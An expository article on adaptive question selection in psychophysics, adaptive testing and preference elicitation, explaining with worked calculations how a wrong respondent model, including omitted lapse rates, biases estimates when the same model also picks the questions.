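# Risks of adaptive query selection when the model of the human is wrong

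## How does an adaptive procedure choose its next question?

Adaptive query selection is a measurement method that chooses each question based on the answers so far. A simple example is a hearing test that plays a fainter tone whenever the listener detects the last one. Vision scientists use the method to find the weakest pattern an eye can detect, and testing organizations use it to grade examinees. Psychologists use it to estimate how impatient or risk-averse a person is, and developers of AI systems can use it to decide which pairs of outputs to show to human raters. The method is appealing because it can take fewer questions than a fixed list. A fixed list has to serve everybody, so many of its questions are too easy or too hard for any one person, and the examiner learns little from them.

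In psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, an adaptive procedure computes each stimulus from the earlier stimuli and responses. *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995) contrasts this with Gustav Fechner's older method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter picks every stimulus before the session begins. Many trials in Fechner's method fall far from the threshold, the stimulus level at which the observer succeeds on some chosen share of trials. The simplest adaptive procedures, called staircases, lower the stimulus after a detection and raise it after a miss, and they assume only that stronger stimuli are easier to detect. More complex procedures use a *respondent model*, a formula that gives the probability of each answer to each question, given unknown traits of the respondent. These procedures can get more information from fewer answers,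 but they make more assumptions that could be wrong, and an error in the formula can affect both how they interpret the answers and which questions they pick.

### The loop

Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, name three ingredients of such a procedure: the model, a prior (the probabilities for the traits before anyone has answered anything) and a utility function, which scores how much a particular answer to a particular question would improve the estimate. Since nobody knows the answer in advance, the procedure averages the score over the answers that the model predicts, does this for every candidate question, and asks the one with the highest average. When the answer comes in, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities:

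p(θ | y, q) = p(θ) · p(y | θ, q) / p(y | q)

Here θ stands for the traits, q for the question and y for the answer. The respondent model is p(y | θ, q), and p(y | q) is the same probability averaged over all values of θ. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the procedure's probabilities for the traits after the answers so far, which becomes the prior for the next round. The loop runs until it meets a stopping rule. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* (Engicht, Bee and Koch, 2026) lists the usual rules for exams, including a maximum number of questions, a time limit and a standard error below some threshold.

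### Expected information gain

The usual utility function is information. The idea goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts, used information theory to compare experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries 0.47. *Expected information gain* is the average reduction in uncertainty about the traits that the model predicts from asking a given question:

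EIG(q) = H[p(θ)] − Σ p(y | q) · H[p(θ | y, q)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent form that is often easier to think with. It is the current uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the person's traits. By this measure, a good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if one knew those traits.

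Suppose a person is equally likely to be type L or type H. An L answers "yes" to question A with probability 0.1, and an H with probability 0.9. For question B, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. The answer to A is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so its uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the type would reduce this to 0.47 bits, so A is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about the type. The answer to B is nearly as uncertain (a 60% chance of "yes", or 0.97 bits), but knowing the type would only reduce this to 0.94 bits, so B is expected to provide just 0.03 bits. The procedure therefore chooses A, and either answer raises the probability of one type to 90%. Asking B instead would have changed the probability of H from 50% to 58% after a "yes" or 38% after a "no".

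The next round starts from the 90% probability. If the rules allow a repeat, asking A again is worth 0.21 bits and asking B 0.01, and a second matching answer to A would raise the probability to almost 99%. The calculation for repeating A assumes that, for a given type, the second answer doesn't depend on the first, which is doubtful if the person remembers the first. The 90% itself holds only if real people of the two types say "yes" at the rates the model lists.

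### Three respondent models

In perception experiments the respondent model is the *psychometric function*, the curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability of a correct or positive response. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, write it as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x; α, β)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus strength x grows. The parameter α sets the curve's position, which is the threshold in a detection task, and β sets its steepness. The other two parameters set the lower and upper limits of performance. The guess rate γ is the chance of answering correctly without seeing anything, which is one half when the observer must say which of two displays held the target. The *lapse rate* λ is the share of trials on which the respondent errs for reasons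 unrelated to the question, such as blinking or pressing the wrong key. With a guess rate of 0.5 and a lapse rate of 0.02, performance ranges from 50% to 98% correct.

Both rates matter in practice. Treutwein pooled 35 sessions of an experiment in which a target appeared in one of nine places. At the weakest stimulus, the observer was right 9.4% of the time, a little below the 11.1% expected from guessing. At stimuli far above threshold, 2.4% of the answers were still wrong. Treutwein notes that the experimenter usually has to set both rates beforehand.

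Exams use an *item response model*, which has an ability θ for each person and a difficulty and other properties for each question. (Test designers call a question an item.) A single formula covers the common versions:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is on the same scale as ability, and the *discrimination* a measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The two-parameter model lets only a and b vary, with the floor c fixed at 0 and the ceiling d fixed at 1. The three-parameter model also lets c vary, to account for weak examinees who guess correctly. The four-parameter model lets d vary as well, to account for strong examinees who make careless mistakes. Barton and Lord introduced the ceiling parameter in 1981. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, they re-scored thousands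 of students on four exams with d at 0.99 and at 0.98, and judged the changes too small to matter in practice.

Adaptive exams mostly choose questions by a relative of expected information gain. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, describe the most common rule: from the questions not yet asked, take the one with the largest Fisher information at the current ability estimate. Fisher information measures how strongly an answer would pin down ability near a given value. In general, with P′ for the slope of the curve,

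I(θ) = P′(θ)² / [P(θ) · (1 − P(θ))]

In the two-parameter model, a question's information is a² · P · (1 − P). Information adds across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

A question with discrimination 1 carries 0.25 units of information when the person's ability equals the question's difficulty. Doubling the discrimination raises this to 1.0. For a person two units away from the question's difficulty, the less discriminating question carries more information, 0.10 against 0.07, because a highly discriminating question separates people only close to its own difficulty. Guessing also reduces information: a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly lowers the 0.25 to 0.15. The rule therefore favors highly discriminating questions whose difficulty matches the person's estimated ability, and that estimate may rest on two or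 three answers. Rainforth and colleagues object to the rule's use of a point estimate of the quantity the test is meant to find. Expected information gain averages over the whole posterior instead.

For preferences the standard model is logistic choice. It gives each option a utility u and makes the probability of choosing option a over option b depend on the difference:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [u(a) − u(b)]))

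Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and machine learning researchers often call it the Boltzmann model. Replacing the utility difference with ability minus difficulty gives the two-parameter exam model again. The parameter β, which is unrelated to the slope above, sets how consistently the person picks the better option, and at β = 0 they pick either option with equal probability.

The procedure also needs a formula for utility. Studies of delay discounting, the trade-off between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, often use a hyperbolic formula. It values a reward of size R after a delay of D days at R / (1 + kD) today, where k is the person's discount rate. If k is 0.01, $100 in thirty days is worth about $77 today. If the alternative is $70 now, a person will wait for the $100 about two times in three when β is 0.1, and practically always when β is 1. The procedure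 has to estimate k and β together from such choices.

Developers use the same kind of model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgments. There the utility is the output of a *reward model*, which is trained on those judgments to score an AI system's behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists actively choosing queries as one of the field's ways to reduce the amount of feedback needed.

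### What a correct model buys

When the model is right, adaptive selection can learn as much from fewer questions. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) used simulations with a known truth to compare adaptive selection with a *random baseline*, the same number of questions drawn at random from the *target distribution*, which is the mix of situations in which the learned estimate will be used. When the true curve and the model were both quadratic, adaptive selection reduced prediction error faster, and both methods ended at the same level. The same held for simulated people choosing between gambles, as long as their choices followed the theory built into the model. Bak and Pillow simulated an observer who reports which of four directions a stimulus is moving in. Their adaptive method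 concentrated on stimuli near the boundaries between one likely response and another, and it recovered the observer's curves more efficiently than stimuli picked uniformly at random.

Human data support the same conclusion, with some reservations. In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) had 58 college students choose between sooner and later rewards. Each student was tested with a procedure that maximized expected information gain and with a staircase, then tested again with both about a month later. The researchers counted how many trials each method needed to reach a reliability of 0.9 between two sessions on the same day.

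| Group | Information-based selection | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit | 7 trials | not reached in 42 trials |
| Students, second visit | 6 trials | 39 trials |
| Patients with a substance use disorder (35) | 11 trials | 27 trials |
| Online workers (808) | 11 trials | not tried |

This is a large gain, but the comparison was with another adaptive method, not a random baseline. Reliability here means agreement between sessions, and two sessions that use the same wrong model can agree closely and both be wrong.

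In vision research, Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022) tested QUEST+, a procedure that picks each stimulus to minimize the expected entropy of the posterior, in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*. Across three tasks and 72 participants, 64 QUEST+ trials gave average thresholds in the same range as 180 to 184 trials of constant stimuli. The two methods agreed less well on individual participants' thresholds, which correlated at 0.69 for judgments of tilt but only at 0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for judgments of which of two patterns appeared first. QUEST+ also gave smaller values for the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference an observer can reliably tell apart (2.75 degrees of tilt against 3.83). Paire and colleagues suspect that 64 trials may be too few to estimate the just-noticeable difference, which depends on the slope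 of the psychometric curve. For exams, Engicht and colleagues describe the benefit of adaptive selection as substantially shorter tests with precision comparable to that of the full-length version.

### How the model can be wrong

Rainforth and colleagues concede that how well all this works depends on how closely the model matches the process that produces the answers. They consider this dependence arguably unavoidable, because choosing a question requires reasoning about answers that nobody has given yet, and they think simpler rules of thumb can do better when no accurate model is available.

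A model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters reproduces how the respondent really answers. In the simulations by Sloman and colleagues, the true curve was quadratic. A straight-line model was misspecified because no slope and intercept can produce a curve, but a cubic model was not, because it becomes quadratic when the coefficient of its cubic term is zero.

That is an error in the shape of the curve. An experimenter can make a similar error by picking the wrong S-curve for F, or by assuming expected utility theory in a preference study when people's choices fit cumulative prospect theory better. Expected utility theory weights each payoff by its probability, while in cumulative prospect theory probabilities are distorted and losses count differently from gains. Sloman and colleagues used these two theories as their realistic case of a wrong model.

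Lapses are a second source of trouble. Prins and Kingdom fix the lapse rate at 0.02 in their worked example. They note that this value is certainly not exactly right, but that ordinary data contain too little information to estimate it. Leaving lapses out of the model altogether can greatly lower the probability it assigns to a wrong answer. For an examinee three units above the difficulty of a question with discrimination 2, the two-parameter model puts the probability of a wrong answer at about 1 in 400. Capping the probability of a correct answer at 0.98 raises this to about 1 in 45, which is nine times as high.

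A model can also omit an attribute that affects the answers. Item response models like those above assume that all the questions measure a single ability, but a mathematics test with wordy problems also measures reading. A utility function that covers only price and delay cannot represent a person's preferences about the seller. Even with the right attributes and the right curve, the noise level can be wrong. Fixing β too high gives every choice too much weight as evidence, and fixing it too low gives every choice too little.

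The remaining two errors violate assumptions about the sequence of answers, which Prins and Kingdom call stability and independence. Stability fails when the respondent changes during the session, by growing careless, learning, or forming a new preference. Paire and colleagues found that participants in the tilt task improved measurably from the first block of trials to the third, in sessions of about an hour. Independence fails when one answer affects another, as when an observer avoids "left" on the sixth trial after saying it five times in a row. Exam designers call the same assumption local independence, which means that, given the test-taker's ability, the probability of a set of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Several questions about one reading passage can easily violate it. Bayes' rule as written above relies on this assumption at every step, because it multiplies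 in each answer as separate evidence. These two errors are also harder to catch, because the standard goodness-of-fit test for a psychometric function checks every assumption except stability and independence, as Prins and Kingdom point out.

### Ordinary noise and poor priors

Under the model, an H says "no" to question A one time in ten, so a "no" from an H is consistent with the model. It is ordinary noise, and further answers average it out. But if the person would say "yes" to A seven times in ten, neither type in the model describes them, and asking more questions will not add a type that does.

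A poor prior is a different fault, and further answers can usually correct it. Suppose the person is an H, but the prior gives H only 5%. Each "yes" to A multiplies the odds of H by nine, so three in a row, if they are independent, raise its probability to 32%, 81% and then 97%. Real procedures seem to behave somewhat like this. Paire and colleagues cite data by Farahbakhsh and others which suggest that QUEST+ recovers at least partly from incorrect prior information.

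If the prior gives the truth zero probability, no number of answers can raise it. Ahn and colleagues encountered this problem with their patients. They had capped the discount rate k at 0.1, found that some patients' estimates sat at the cap, and raised it to 1 after fifteen patients. The formula stayed the same, but until the cap was raised, the model was in effect misspecified for the most impatient people in the sample. Adaptive exams routinely have a milder form of this problem. They take each question's difficulty and discrimination from an earlier calibration study and, as Fink and colleagues stress, treat these estimates as known values although they contain error. When the estimates are slightly wrong, generally no single ability value gives the right probabilities for all the questions.

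## Why is a wrong model worse when it also picks the questions?

A wrong model of the respondent does damage even when the questions are fixed in advance, and more data generally cannot repair it, as the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes. An adaptive procedure also uses the model to choose the questions, and *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) starts from this double reliance. It isn't obvious that the second use adds harm, because a standard result in statistics allows the analyst to ignore how the procedure chose its questions.

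### Why selection drops out of the calculation

Let s(qₜ | past) be the probability that the procedure asks question qₜ, given all the earlier questions and answers. For a person with traits θ, the probability of a whole session is

p(session | θ) = ∏ₜ s(qₜ | past) · p(yₜ | θ, qₜ)

The procedure has access only to the recorded answers, not the traits, so the selection terms don't contain θ and cancel in Bayes' rule. The posterior is therefore the same as if an examiner had chosen the same questions beforehand. In the example with types L and H, a "yes" to question A multiplies the odds of H by nine, whether the procedure picked A for its information or at random.

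Statisticians call such selection ignorable. Adaptive exams depend on it because each examinee answers only a small part of the question pool, and the other answers are missing. Han and Guo (2014) explain in *Impact of Violation of the Missing-at-Random Assumption* that researchers usually treat these answers as "missing at random", meaning that the choice of questions depends on the answers the examinee gave and not on those they would have given to the rest. This condition can fail if, for example, a teacher uses school grades to steer weak pupils toward easy questions and the analyst leaves the grades out. The selection then carries information about ability that the analysis lacks.

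Tests of several abilities at once probably still meet the condition, although Han and Guo argue that they also break it because their selection rules use the correlation between the abilities. That correlation is part of the model, and the rule still responds only to recorded answers, so the selection terms cancel as before. The larger estimation errors in Han and Guo's simulated tests may have another cause, such as the narrow range of ability among the people who receive any one question.

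A correct model also keeps the choice of questions from biasing the estimate in the long run. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) studies learning from one distribution of inputs to make predictions on another. For a large class of correct models, ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter that makes the observed answers most probable, finds the best predictor for the target distribution without adjustment. Its excess error shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of answers and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information of the questions asked and of the target distribution. No other method has a better worst-case rate. The choice of questions therefore affects only how fast the estimate converges. The theorem assumes independent draws, which adaptive selection violates, but the reason behind it is general.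 One value of θ is right for every question, so any sufficiently varied set of questions leads to it.

### Where a wrong model ends up

The cancellation is algebraic, so it holds for a wrong model too. But when the model is wrong, there may be no value of θ that gives the right probabilities for all the questions. According to Rainforth and colleagues, if a wrong model picks the questions but a correct model analyzes the answers, the conclusions are still sound in theory. An unrepresentative set of questions becomes harmful when the model that interprets the answers is wrong, and an adaptive procedure normally uses the same model for both tasks.

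Under fairly general conditions, a wrong model's posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameter, the value that brings the model closest to the truth on the mix of questions it was fitted to. If d(q) is the share of question q in that mix,

θ*(d) = the θ that minimizes Σ d(q) · KL(truth at q ‖ model at q with θ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero only when the two agree. When the model is right, a single θ makes every term zero, so the shares d(q) don't affect which θ fits best. If the model is wrong, a θ that fits one question well may fit another badly, and the best overall θ then depends on each question's share.

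In the earlier example with two types, the choice of questions can determine which type the procedure settles on. An L says "yes" to question A with probability 0.1 and to question B with probability 0.5, while an H does so with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7. Suppose the real person says "yes" to A seven times in ten and to B five times in ten. Each answer to A then multiplies the odds of H by a geometric mean of about 2.4, and each answer to B by about 0.92. Asking only A eventually leads to certainty that the person is an H, while asking only B leads to certainty that the same person is an L. If the questions are mixed at random, the procedure settles on H when A makes up more than about 9% of them.

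In this model, question A has higher expected information gain than question B whatever the current probabilities are. If the rules allow repeats, the procedure keeps asking A forever and settles on type H. That is the wrong choice if the estimate will be used to predict answers to B, because type L gives exactly the right probability for B and type H's is 20 percentage points too high.

For straight-line models, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in a proposition in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of x if and only if the true average of y is not a linear function of x. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), proposes this dependence as the definition of misspecification. Buja and colleagues point out that two studies can therefore use the same variables and the same model and still estimate different parameters, only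 because their x values lie in different places. Adaptive selection can cause this within a single study. Two people who would answer every question alike can receive different questions after a lucky or unlucky start, and a wrong model may then give them different scores.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

The effect is easiest to calculate in full when the model is a straight line. Let x be the strength of a stimulus, between 0 and 1, and let the respondent's average rating be y = x². Individual ratings vary around this average with variance σ². The target distribution is uniform, so every strength matters equally. The model is y = a + bx, with the same noise variance.

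Start with questions spread uniformly over the range. The best slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. The covariance is 1/4 − (1/2)(1/3) = 1/12, the variance is also 1/12, and the slope is therefore 1. The line has to pass through the two averages, x = 1/2 and y = 1/3, which makes the intercept −1/6. With unlimited answers, the mean squared error over the target distribution is

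∫₀¹ (x² − x + 1/6)² dx = 1/180

A model that chooses the questions can estimate the slope from fewer answers. The variance of the estimated slope is σ²/(n·v), where v is the variance of the x values asked. Uniform questions have v = 1/12. Asking half the questions at 0 and half at 1 gives v = 1/4, the largest value the range permits, so the same precision takes a third as many answers. Rainforth and colleagues use the same case as an extreme example, in which the expected information gain about a line's coefficients is greatest at the ends of the range regardless of the prior.

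At 0 the average rating is 0, and at 1 it is 1. The fitted line approaches y = x, and its error is

∫₀¹ (x − x²)² dx = 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 = 1/30

Asking only at the endpoints gives six times the error of asking uniformly. Both designs give a line with the same slope, but the endpoint line is 1/6 higher because it is fitted without ratings from the middle, where the true ratings fall below it. At x = 1/2, it predicts a rating of 0.5, but the true rating is 0.25.

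With few answers, the endpoint design is still better, because noise adds only 4σ²/(3n) to its error, compared with about 2σ²/n for evenly spread questions. For σ = 1, the expected errors are as follows.

| Number of answers | Questions spread evenly | Questions only at 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.172 | 0.144 |
| 24 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 240 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| 2,400 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Limit | 0.0056 | 0.0333 |

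The two designs perform equally well at 24σ² answers, so the efficient design stays ahead for longer when the respondent is noisier. After that point it is always worse, and a researcher who compared both designs in a short pilot would pick the wrong one for a long study.

The data would not reveal the mistake either. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the model fits the average answers at 0 and 1 perfectly, and the remaining scatter is noise of the size the model predicts. A goodness-of-fit test can't detect the error because the data contain no third value of x. Reweighting the answers to match the target distribution would not help. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* proves guarantees for a weighted estimator under a wrong model, but they require a bound on the ratio between the target's share of each region and the data's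 share. No such bound exists here, because none of the data lie between 0 and 1.

### Box and Draper's choice of questions

Statisticians studied this problem long before computers chose questions. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, considered an experimenter who fits a line over the range −1 to 1 when the truth is quadratic. They split the expected squared error into "variance error", which comes from noise in the answers, and "bias error", which comes from the line's inability to bend. For questions placed symmetrically around the center, multiplying the error by N/σ² gives

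J = [1 + 1/(3c)] + α² · [(c − 1/3)² + 4/45]

Here N is the number of answers, c is the mean squared distance of the questions from the center, and α is √N/σ times the coefficient of x² in the true curve. The first bracket is the variance error. It falls as c grows, so minimizing it alone moves the questions as far out as they can go. The second bracket is the bias error, which is smallest at c = 1/3, the value for a uniform spread. Putting questions only at the two ends gives c = 1 and raises the second bracket from 4/45 to 24/45, the same factor of six as before.

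The best spread depends on how much of the error comes from bias. Box and Draper measured spread by √c, which is 1 for the endpoint design and 0.58 for a uniform one. The best value is 0.58 if bias is the only concern, 0.62 if bias and variance contribute equally, and only 0.72 even when variance contributes four times as much as bias. They found it "somewhat remarkable" that in typical cases the best design is nearly the one an experimenter would choose by ignoring variance. They suggested that if one of the two errors had to be left out of the planning, it might be better to leave out variance.

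They admitted that their idea of a typical case, in which the two errors contribute equally, was imprecise. But α grows with √N, so a long session moves toward the case where bias dominates, wherever it starts. In the rating example with σ = 1, the best spread falls to 0.72 after about 53 answers and to 0.62 after about 320. A rule that maximizes information about the line's coefficients keeps asking at the ends for the whole session.

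Box and Draper also wanted the design to expose a wrong model. Curvature increases the leftover scatter in proportion to m − c², where m is the average fourth power of the questions' distances from the center. For the endpoint design, m and c² are both 1, so curvature adds no scatter. For a given spread, the design most sensitive to curvature puts two questions at equal distances on either side of the center and all the others at the center. Box and Draper thought this design was unattractive too, because it would work badly if the true curve also had a cubic term. Their theorem implies that an experimenter who knows nothing about the curve's shape should spread the questions evenly, though Box and Draper considered such ignorance unrealistic for most smooth relationships.

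The warning also applies to choosing questions by how much information they are expected to provide. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) compared three such criteria and observed that all of them assume the true answer is among the hypotheses considered, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

### Measuring active learning bias

Sloman and colleagues tested that weakness directly for Bayesian adaptive selection. They defined active learning bias by comparing the model trained on selected questions with the best-fitting model for the target distribution:

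active learning bias = (expected loss of the adaptively trained model) / (expected loss of the best-fitting model) − 1

Loss here is the negative log-likelihood of new answers, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the respondent's actual answer. Both losses are averages over the target distribution. A value of 0.1 means the loss is 10% higher than the lowest the wrong model can achieve. The measure is defined in the limit of many answers, where random questions from the target distribution lead to the best-fitting model. The formula therefore measures the lasting disadvantage of adaptive questions compared with random ones. In practice, Sloman and colleagues calculated it after 100 questions.

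In their main simulations, x ranged uniformly from 0 to 100, the true function was a quadratic with random coefficients, and the noise had a standard deviation of 100. They ran 1,000 experiments for each model. When the model was a line, adaptive selection ended with a higher loss than random selection. When the model was a quadratic or a cubic, no such gap remained. The cubic result shows that a model more complicated than the true function does no lasting harm, as long as it includes the true function as a special case.

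The bias also grew with the size of the model's error. Sloman and colleagues measured this error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the best-fitting model, averaged over the target distribution. They found the relationship across the 1,000 experiments with a line, and again when they fitted quadratic models to cubic truths.

#### The questions did not depend on the answers

Sloman and colleagues had expected a particular mechanism: the more wrong the model, the more mistaken the procedure would be about which questions are informative. In these simulations that cannot explain the relationship. For a polynomial model with known noise, the expected information gain is

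EIG(x) = ½ log(σ² + φ(x) · S · φ(x)ᵀ) − log σ

where φ(x) is the list of powers 1, x, x² and so on, and S describes the current uncertainty about the coefficients. Each new answer changes the estimated coefficients, but the reduction in S depends only on the value of x asked and on the assumed noise. The answer itself has no effect on S. The procedure could therefore print its whole list of questions before the session begins, and the list would be the same for a respondent whose true curve is nearly straight and for one whose curve bends sharply.

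Because the selector assumed a straight line, it would have chosen the ends of the range whatever the answers were. The harm came from fitting that line to questions that poorly represented the target. The amount of harm depended on how far the true curve departed from a line in the places the procedure had neglected. Sloman and colleagues saw the same pattern when they restricted the range of x by hand, without active learning. Unrepresentative questions do not always make a wrong model worse. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) shows that the error from the sample can also offset the model's own error.

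#### Assuming more noise

Sloman and colleagues removed the bias by setting the model's noise standard deviation to 1,000 instead of the true 100. Adaptive and random questions then led to almost identical losses, both for lines fitted to quadratic curves and for quadratic models fitted to cubic ones. A larger noise setting also shifts the chosen questions slightly, so they repeated the test with the questions selected under the smaller setting and used the larger one only to fit the answers. The bias fell by nearly as much, so the improvement came almost entirely from the wider spread of the model's predictions.

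Assuming more noise therefore helps less than it first appears to. In a model with normally distributed noise, a squared prediction error enters the loss divided by 2σ², so making σ ten times larger shrinks the penalty for the same error a hundredfold. In the rating example, if the prior is weak, the endpoint questions lead to the line y = x for any assumed σ, and the mean squared error stays at 1/30. A larger σ only increases the uncertainty assigned to the predictions. That helps someone who needs realistic uncertainty estimates, but it does little for a clinician who wants the parameter itself. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that assuming more noise weakens what one can conclude from a limited number of answers.

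### A gambler the model cannot describe

Polynomial models are a special case, so Sloman and colleagues also simulated people choosing between gambles. Each of 200 random gambles offered a gain G with probability p and a loss otherwise, and the alternative was to receive nothing for certain. The model followed a simple version of expected utility theory. Writing ℓ for the size of the loss, the value of a gamble was

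V = p · G^α − (1 − p) · ℓ^α

with one unknown parameter α between 0 and 1. The probability of accepting the gamble was 1 / (1 + exp(−εV)), with the sensitivity ε fixed at 1. The simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory:

V = w(p) · G^α − w(1 − p) · Λ · ℓ^α, with w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

The function w distorts probabilities, and Λ, drawn between 1 and 2, makes losses weigh more than gains. Sloman and colleagues set the parameters so that no value of α in the simpler theory could reproduce the choices.

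The expected utility model predicts a 50% chance that a person will accept a gamble with even odds of winning or losing $10, because the two terms cancel for every α. For a person with α = 0.5, γ = 0.7 and Λ = 2, the gamble's value is about −1.46 and the chance of acceptance is about 19%. Since the model's prediction is the same for every α, adjusting α can't close this gap, and the gamble's expected information gain is exactly zero. The procedure would therefore avoid the question that most plainly shows the model to be wrong, just as the endpoint design avoids the middle of the curve.

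After 100 choices in each of 1,000 simulations, selecting gambles adaptively led to systematically higher loss than selecting them at random, but not when the simulated people followed expected utility theory. More severe misspecification again tended to mean more bias, although the relationship was weaker than for polynomials. Lowering ε to 0.1, which means modeling choices as noisier, also helped here. Sloman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a third task, in which they fitted a model without curvature to yes-or-no answers from a curved one. Assuming more noise in that task reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

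These simulations, which have an error built in on purpose, show that a plausible mistake about human choice can make adaptive questions worse than random ones. They do not show how often real respondents depart from a model by enough to matter. The comparison also favors the random baseline in one respect, because its questions come from the same distribution of gambles on which the model will be judged, and researchers often do not know that distribution so well.

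In the gamble task, unlike the polynomial one, the answers influence the next question. Which gambles look informative depends on the current estimate of α, and a wrong model can distort that estimate from the first few choices. The higher loss may therefore arise both because the model is fit to unrepresentative questions and because the answers misdirect the selection of later ones. The simulation compared complete procedures and did not separate these effects. Psychometric functions and item response models are nonlinear in the same way, so in perception experiments and exams one careless answer can change which question comes next.

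## How far off are perceptual thresholds when the observer model is wrong?

Vision scientists often estimate thresholds with QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983. The experimenter sets the slope, guess rate and lapse rate of the psychometric function in advance, and QUEST calculates a posterior for the threshold alone. It presents the next stimulus at or near the current estimate, such as the most probable threshold or a chosen quantile of the posterior. ZEST, a similar method, uses the posterior mean.

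The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler introduced in 1999, estimates the slope as well as the threshold. It stores a probability for each combination of the two on a grid, and presents the stimulus expected to give the most information about them.

| Method | Estimates | Holds fixed | Next stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | Threshold | Slope, guess rate, lapse rate | At or near the current threshold estimate |
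| ZEST | Threshold | Slope, guess rate, lapse rate | At the average of the posterior |
| Psi | Threshold and slope | Guess rate, lapse rate | Most informative about threshold and slope |
| Psi-marginal | Any parameters the experimenter chooses | Usually the guess rate | Most informative about the parameters of interest |

Slopes and lapse rates vary from person to person, but according to *Fitting the psychometric function*, researchers have rarely checked what adaptive methods assume about the shape of the psychometric curve.

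### One lapse on an easy trial

Suppose an observer in a two-choice task has a threshold of 0 on some scale of stimulus strength, and the true curve is logistic with a slope of 1. The method uses the right slope but assumes no lapses. For simplicity, suppose it considers only two thresholds, 0 and 3, and the earlier answers favor 0 by ten to one. The observer then sneezes during a very easy trial, at strength 6, and presses the wrong key.

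The model would give this error a probability of 0.12% if the threshold were 0 and 2.4%, about 19 times as high, if it were 3. The error therefore shifts the odds from ten to one in favor of the true threshold of 0 to about two to one against it. ZEST, which tests at the probability-weighted average of the thresholds, would raise its next stimulus from 0.27 to 1.97. Restoring the earlier odds would take seven correct answers in a row at a strength midway between the two thresholds.

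If the model allows for a lapse rate of 0.02, the same error has a probability of 2.1% under the lower threshold and 4.3% under the higher one. The odds in favor of the lower threshold fall only from 10:1 to 5:1, and the next stimulus rises to 0.50. A small allowance for lapses removes most of the effect because a lapse can now also explain the error.

A method that also estimates the slope can fit a lapse with a flatter curve. Suppose the observer gets 25 of 40 trials right at strength −1 and 39 of 40 at strength 3. Correcting for guesses turns these proportions into heights of 0.25 and 0.95 on the underlying S-curve. The log-odds of those heights are −1.10 and 2.94. A straight line through them has a slope of 1.01 and crosses zero at the estimated threshold, 0.09. If a lapse makes one of the 39 correct answers wrong, the second height falls to 0.90 and its log-odds to 2.20. The slope then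 drops to 0.82 and the estimated threshold rises to 0.33.

| Correct at strength 3 | Assumed lapse rate 0 | Assumed lapse rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 39 of 40 | threshold 0.09, slope 1.01 | threshold −0.25, slope 1.40 |
| 38 of 40 | threshold 0.33, slope 0.82 | threshold 0.11, slope 0.94 |

The right-hand column shows that allowing for lapses makes the curve too steep and the threshold too low if the observer did not lapse.

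These are effects of chance in a short session, but a wrong lapse rate also causes an error that remains however many trials are run, and its size depends on which stimulus strengths are tested. Suppose the observer lapses on 4% of trials, the model assumes none, and the experimenter collects unlimited answers at the true threshold and at one other strength. If the other strength is 1, the estimated slope settles at 0.88 and the threshold at 0.18. If it is 5, they settle at 0.50 and 0.32. Easy stimuli increase the error from a wrong lapse rate, but they also provide most of the information about the lapse rate.

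### Estimating the lapse rate afterwards

Running an adaptive session as usual and estimating the lapse rate when fitting the final curve may not remove the bias that comes from assuming the rate is zero. Wichmann and Hill recommended this approach in an influential 2001 paper and reported that it left thresholds and slopes essentially unbiased. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the test with many simulated experiments and, like Wichmann and Hill, found significant bias when the lapse rate was assumed to be zero. But letting the rate vary in the fit still left systematic errors in both threshold and slope.

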